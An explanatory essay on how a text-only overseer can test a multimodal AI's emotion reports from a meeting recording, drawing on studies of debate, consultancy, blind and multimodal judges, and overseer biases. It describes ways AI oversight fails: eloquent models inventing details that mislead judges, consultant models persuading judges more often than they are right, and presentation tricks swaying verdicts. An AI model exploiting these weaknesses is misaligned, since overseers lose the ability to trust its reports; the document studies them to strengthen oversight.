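Splitting a report is most useful when one of its parts is false. Zeng and colleagues describe a clip in which a woman says, "I'm sorry, I'm wrong." R1-Omni reported raised eyebrows and an aggressive tone, and concluded that she was angry with the man beside her. The judge rejected those details. When the researchers used the judge's verdicts to steer R1-Omni as it wrote a new description, it reported a downward gaze and a falling tone, and concluded that she was sad.

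Across all the clips, this steering cut AffectGPT's perceptual rate from 47.6% to 28.1%, but its psychological rate only from 25.2% to 22.5%. Its F1 score for matching human emotion labels rose from 52.2 to 55.2, so removing two-fifths of the errors in its descriptions made its emotion words only slightly better. The fall in the rates may also be overstated, because the same evaluator guided the descriptions and then scored them.

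True details are a weaker reason to trust a report than an invented detail is to distrust it, although a report with an invented detail may still reach the right conclusion. Zeng and colleagues found that when the judge had accepted a model's logic, it still rejected the conclusion in 12.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-Omni, 21.3% for AffectGPT and 53.4% for R1-Omni. These figures are close to the models' overall rates of unsupported conclusions (12.6%, 22.2% and 46.0%), so in this test, knowing that the logic had passed was almost no help in predicting whether the conclusion would pass.

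Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EmotionHallucer*, treat this kind of mistake as a separate category, in which a model reads every signal correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. Their example is someone with a furrowed brow and a tense voice who says, "I can't believe this happened again." They consider "frustration" correct and list "excitement" and "anger" as errors. Excitement is a poor reading, but the brow, voice and words fit anger about as well as frustration, and the example doesn't explain why only frustration is correct.

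Mechanical checks avoid such disputes because they do not test the emotion word itself. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) describes a system that must cite a frame, a time span or a phrase for each observation. When the system's final answer is wrong, software recalculates the pitch, loudness and speaking rate at the cited time and accepts the system's figures if they are within 15% of the recalculated ones. For a claim about a facial expression, the software confirms only that the frame contains a face. By design, these checks do not settle whether "the speaker appears frustrated" is a correct reading.

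A language model then decides whether the cited evidence supports each claim. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 examples, which are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%). The evidence can also already contain the answer, because the system's instructions ask for both each observation and its emotional meaning. If the evidence reads "her pitch varies widely, which suggests agitation", then "she is agitated" follows easily, whether or not varied pitch is a sign of agitation.

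Some wrong answers pass every check. Rashno and Zulkernine call these cases "irreducible" and exclude them from repair, since no particular part of the system appears to be at fault.

The report on the woman in the meeting could have the same problem. A helper might confirm that her brows are raised, she is gripping the table, she paused, and a colleague has just announced the end of her project. She could still be anxious about her job, furious with the colleague or trying to work out what to say. Further details would help only if they were more common in anxious people than in angry or puzzled ones, and confirming that the details are present doesn't show whether they are more common.

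## What an overseer can test without seeing or hearing the input

The helper who confirmed those details about the woman in the meeting had the recording. An overseer who has only text can instead ask two models that have the recording to argue about the report, then decide which argument is better. AI researchers call this debate, and have studied it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

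*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game, in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, if one model recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination.

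### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that never saw a whole digit. Two search programs could see the whole digit. One named the correct digit and the other named a false one, then they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the two programs picked the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the other program didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start.

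The programs could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues considered this essential, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. When a program lied successfully, it usually passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected this happened because the programs could reveal only the bright pixels that make up a digit, so the honest program couldn't show the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

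A later version of the experiment suggests that the judge gained less from the agents' arguing than from the pixels they showed it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and picks all the evidence for it. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had learned only from random cells, a capable single agent could exploit its weaknesses, and debate prevented this. Consultancy worked about as well as debate once the judge had practised on cells that agents had picked to persuade it.

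### What would settle a dispute over "anxious"

Irving and colleagues also had people play the game informally, using a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. An honest player might claim that a small rectangle contained the cat's green eye, and a liar might answer that it was a blade of grass. They could then narrow the dispute until it depended on the colour of one pixel, which the honest player would reveal.

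Suppose one model argues that the woman in the meeting is anxious, and another that she is only trying to read the slide. They can settle whether her brows are raised, how small the print is and what her colleague had just announced. But they could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether she is anxious, and nothing in the recording would settle it.

The evidence needed to settle a debate depends on the kind of claim. A panel that watches the recording can settle whether observers would call the woman in it anxious. If the claim is about what she feels, the closest thing to a direct check is her own answer. An overseer should therefore require both models to specify which claim they are debating before they start.

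In debates about text, a quotation can play a role like the pixel's, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters quoted the text to the judge. In *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), models debate whether a video is a scam and must support every factual statement about the video with a frame or a quotation of at most 40 words. An overseer with a transcript of the meeting could check a quotation about missed deadlines, but a cited frame is of little use to someone who can't open it.

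Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a more exact condition. A person can accept a claim based on several small checks if each check has a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it. If that limit is 50% for each of five checks, regardless of the earlier results, a false claim will pass all five at most about 3% of the time. If the limit is 90%, it could pass all five 59% of the time. "Her brows are raised" is probably closer to a 90% check on "she is anxious", because people raise their brows for many other reasons. The theory doesn't cover statements with no definite truth value, which may include some emotion reports.

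### A judge that never sees the picture

Adhikari and Lapata tested debate with four vision models of about 7 billion parameters each and a judge that could read only text. Two models debated a question only when they disagreed about it, and each defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge rated every premise in their arguments for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checked whether a debater's premises contradicted its own description of the image.

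The questions came from three standard tests, which cover perception, mathematics with diagrams and college-level subjects. The table shows percentage accuracy on the questions that the models answered differently.

| Model | Debate | Consultancy | Answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Molmo-D | 58.7 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| Molmo-O | 59.3 | 46.5 | 30.7 |

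Debate helped the weakest model most and was barely better than consultancy for the strongest. In consultancy, most of the models convinced the judge much more often than they were right.

The judge couldn't see, but it was stronger than the debaters in other ways. It was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, so some of the improvement may have come from its own skill at mathematics and logic. That skill would help less in judging whether "anxious" is the right label. The questions also had answer keys, which the researchers needed to confirm that debate had helped.

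Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that invents what it describes can lead the judge to a false conclusion. The consistency check doesn't prevent this, since a model can invent a trembling hand and mention it in both its description and its argument. Debate also can't expose a mistake that both models make. If both inferred a "hostile tone" from the man's complaint about excuses, they would agree and there would be no debate.

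Other research suggests that a judge has to be able to check what it reads. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge verified the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge mostly treated the objections as testimony rather than checking them. A judge that can't see the input has little choice but to treat a claim about someone's face the same way.

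Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An overseer could therefore ask a second model for one written critique of the emotion report instead of a full debate. However, the researchers say their findings may not carry over to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

Revising to satisfy a blind judge can make a model's work worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, had a model revise its answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of instructions that the answers followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without the judge's advice raised it to 87%. An overseer who has only the text should therefore be wary of sending an emotion report back with corrections.

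### Editing the picture to test the judge

A company might use another multimodal model to check the emotion reports in its meeting summaries. That judge has access to the recording, but the overseer needs to know whether the judge uses it. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) audited nine multimodal judges by editing images.

Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40 and a piece of reasoning says it stands at 55. The judge should reject the reasoning. The researchers then redraw the bar at 55 and leave the text as it was, so the judge should now accept it. As a control, they also re-encode the original image without changing what it shows. The audit produces two scores:

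- The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, minus the share that change after the re-encoding. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that follows every edit perfectly scores 1.
- The detection rate uses only the original image. The judge rates a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one visual error, and the rate is how often it prefers the correct one. Without the image, it should manage 50% at most.

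An auditor might conclude from a low grounding score that the judge ignores images. But the judge may have read the original bar correctly and misread the redrawn one, in which case its verdict wouldn't change either. Under some simplifying assumptions, the two scores reveal how often this happens:

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

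If a judge has a detection rate of 0.80, has a grounding score of 0.40 and changes 0.05 of its verdicts after re-encoding, it misses 0.35. It reads the original correctly 80% of the time and the edited image 45% of the time.

The researchers tested each judge on four sets of questions, which gave 36 results. In six, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 50%, so an auditor using only the grounding score would have wrongly rejected the judge. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct reasoning on all 22 questions but had a grounding score of 0. In that set, the cut-off between accepting and rejecting an answer could hide changes in a judge's underlying ratings. The 50% threshold is slightly lenient, because one judge reached 64% on one set without any image, though that may have been luck.

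Judges that do well on both scores can still make bad decisions. When the judges had to choose the best of several answers about charts, neither score reliably predicted how often they chose one that contradicted the image.

Khanbayov and Kurban could use only visual facts that an edit can exactly reverse. They dropped one set of photographs because, after seven rounds of fixes, only 70% of the edits were valid. They didn't test emotion words, but it seems their method would rarely work on them. An editor could change the sign by the door from 306 to 309, or lower the woman's brows, and know that a sentence about the number or the brows had become false. But lowering her brows doesn't make "she is anxious" false. If the judge still accepted "anxious" after the edit, it might have ignored the face, or it might have judged correctly that she was anxious either way. An editor could change her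 face until most raters stopped calling her anxious, but that would shift their opinion without exactly reversing a fact.

### Seven tests for the meeting summary

An overseer can still test a report for particular weaknesses. Several of these tests require someone to send parts of the recording back to the model, but the overseer doesn't have to see or hear them. The evidence for these tests comes from experiments on models and raters, not from trials in which overseers used them.

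| Test | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a description before an interpretation | Invented details, or an emotion word that the details don't support | A wrong reading of true details |
| Compare answers from the crop, the context and the transcript | A claim about a face or voice that the model could have got elsewhere | Which source the model used when it had them all |
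| Keep the words and change the tone | A model that ignores the voice | A wrong idea of what the tone means |
| Ask raters who have the recording | A reading that few observers share | A stereotype that the raters share |
| Use clips with known self-reports | A model that is often wrong about felt emotion | Which of its new reports are wrong |
| Check later events | A reading that predicts behaviour that doesn't follow | A feeling that never affects behaviour |
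| Ask for rival readings | A conclusion that the overseer accepted too early | A wrong reading that fits as well as the right one |

The overseer can ask the model to describe the woman's face, hands and voice without emotion words, then give only that description to a second model and ask it to name the emotion. If the second model answers "surprised or puzzled" where the first said "anxious", the first probably relied on something it left out of the description. Using two models also keeps the first from choosing details to match an emotion it has already named, as GPT-4o may have done. But Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that checking the description against the crop does little to confirm the emotion word.

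Someone gives the model the crop of the woman's face, the same frame with her face covered, and the transcript, each in a fresh session. If the model calls her anxious from the transcript alone but "surprised" from the crop, the box around her face is poor evidence for its report that she is anxious. If it calls the man hostile from his words alone, the report adds little to what the overseer could read in the transcript, though the model may still have used his voice when it made the report.

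A blank image is a poor substitute for a covered face. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong image, so they were partly reacting to having no picture. The overseer should also send a crop of a different person. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) checks whether a model says that an image is blank or unrelated to the question, or describes the missing subject as if it were there. A model fails if it is given a photograph of a car park and still reports that the woman is anxious.

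One test is to have an actor or a speech synthesiser say words in a tone that doesn't match them. For example, the speaker says "That's the third deadline your team has missed, and I'm tired of excuses" calmly, then says "Let's go back to slide four" with hostility. A model that calls only the first clip hostile is relying on the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on synthetic readings than on original recordings, so changing how the words are spoken can reveal whether a model uses sound.

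The image audit suggests two precautions. The overseer should include a re-encoded copy of the original clip, to see whether the model's answers change even when the speech doesn't. They should also ask the model which of two versions of a sentence sounds more hostile. If it answers correctly but calls both versions hostile, it can hear the difference but gives it too little weight. If it can't tell them apart, it may be unable to hear the difference, or the actor may have made the difference too small.

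**Raters with access.** Five people watch the meeting from well before 02:14 and write down what they perceive before they read the model's report or talk to each other. The overseer should ask for all five answers, not only the most common one. Kumar and colleagues' work supports using raters with access, by analogy. Their judges looked for errors in text. The best judge without the source document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (0.5 is chance), and the worst judge with it had 0.775. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. An ordinary viewer with the recording may therefore be more useful than an expensive model with the summary, though people disagree far more when rating emotion than when checking facts.

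**Known self-reports.** The overseer tests the model on clips of people who said at the time what they felt, such as the students in the Korean debates. If the model calls the speaker anxious in 20 clips and 8 of those speakers had reported anxiety, its reports of anxiety were right 40% of the time, but with 20 clips the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The overseer needs separate figures for each emotion, since a model can do well on happiness and badly on surprise, as the face software in the MetaTutor study did. The clips should come from meetings similar to those the model will report on, and the model must not have trained on them.

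**Later events.** Someone cuts the recording at 02:19 and asks the model what the man will do next if he is hostile. It might predict that he will interrupt the other team or refuse its proposal. The overseer then checks the rest of the transcript. Because some people interrupt all the time, the overseer also compares what happened next with what happened after moments the model didn't flag. There is little evidence so far on how well expressions predict behaviour. The overseer also shouldn't act on the report before checking it, because acting on it could make it come true. For example, a woman may become anxious because her manager took her off a presentation for looking anxious.

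**Rival readings.** The overseer asks the model for the best case that the woman is anxious, that she is puzzled and that she is tired, and then asks what would distinguish them. If the model answers "she would look relieved when someone enlarged the slide", a helper can check for that. If the model can't suggest anything, its confidence in "anxious" has little basis. A fluent model can argue for almost any reading, so a good argument that she is tired is weak evidence that she is tired.

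### When the overseer already expects the answer

Rival readings also help counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A manager who thinks the woman can't handle pressure will readily accept "looks anxious". A helper who reads the word before opening the crop may see anxiety in a face they would otherwise have called attentive.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult a model that had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

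Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time at the end, compared with 69% for the others, but they hadn't improved significantly more. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, and they made people defer to it less. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of the model's wrong answers, so this result needs confirmation. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

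Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, are more optimistic about human judges. They asked people which of two statements about a little-known technology was true, before and after a debate between models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be chance. These debates were about matters of fact, so a debater could correct a false belief with information. The recording may not contain equivalent information about the woman's feelings.

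Presentation can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers made one side's argument longer, more technical or less logical, or changed how it used earlier information. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. They couldn't establish the effect of technical language alone. Even so, an overseer should ask whether "action unit 4 with elevated vocal pitch" would seem as convincing if it were reworded as "he lowered his brows and spoke in a higher voice".

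An overseer can reduce these biases with little effort. The helper should receive the crop along with several that the model didn't flag, and should describe it before learning what the model said about it. The overseer should write down how likely the claim seems before reading the model's arguments. If several people judge the report, they should vote before they discuss it. Carro and colleagues found that, on panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

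### When to record "cannot be determined"

After these tests, an overseer may have confirmed everything in a report except the emotion word. The overseer should then mark only the uncertain part "cannot be determined," which doesn't mean that the woman was calm. An entry could read: "Her brows were raised. Two of five viewers called her anxious. Whether she felt anxious cannot be determined from the recording."

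The following are working rules and not tested thresholds. An overseer should record "cannot be determined" if:

- nobody can say whether the report describes what the person felt or what observers perceived;
- a rival reading explains the confirmed details equally well;
- the report depends on something that neither the overseer nor any helper can check;
- the claim is about tone, but the model gives the same answer from the transcript and nobody has checked the voice;
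- the report claims to describe what most observers perceive, but the raters are divided.

How sure the overseer needs to be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting a false report does harm C and leaving out a true one does harm B, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance that the report is true exceeds C / (B + C). If a false report in an employee's file does four times as much harm as a missing one, the chance must be above 80%. The scowl in the earlier example falls well short of that, since it gave only an 18% to 40% chance of anger. Asking the woman privately whether she is worried would do much less harm if the report were wrong, so a manager could reasonably do that on weaker evidence without recording anything.

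An overseer who always abstains never accepts a false report but is useless. Irving and colleagues foresaw this problem in debate and proposed that judges reward a model for admitting ignorance only if it can also show that the ignorance is justified. "I can't tell" should therefore come with a reason that a helper can check, such as "her face is out of frame when he makes the announcement".

An overseer can use the clips with known self-reports to check whether the abstentions are useful. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 clips when it must answer every time. If it abstains on 50 and is right about 40 of the rest, its accuracy rises to 80%, so it is abstaining on the harder clips. If it is right about only 30 of the rest, it has withheld half its reports without improving its accuracy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc found both patterns when one model questioned another about difficult science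 problems. The answers that were left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.
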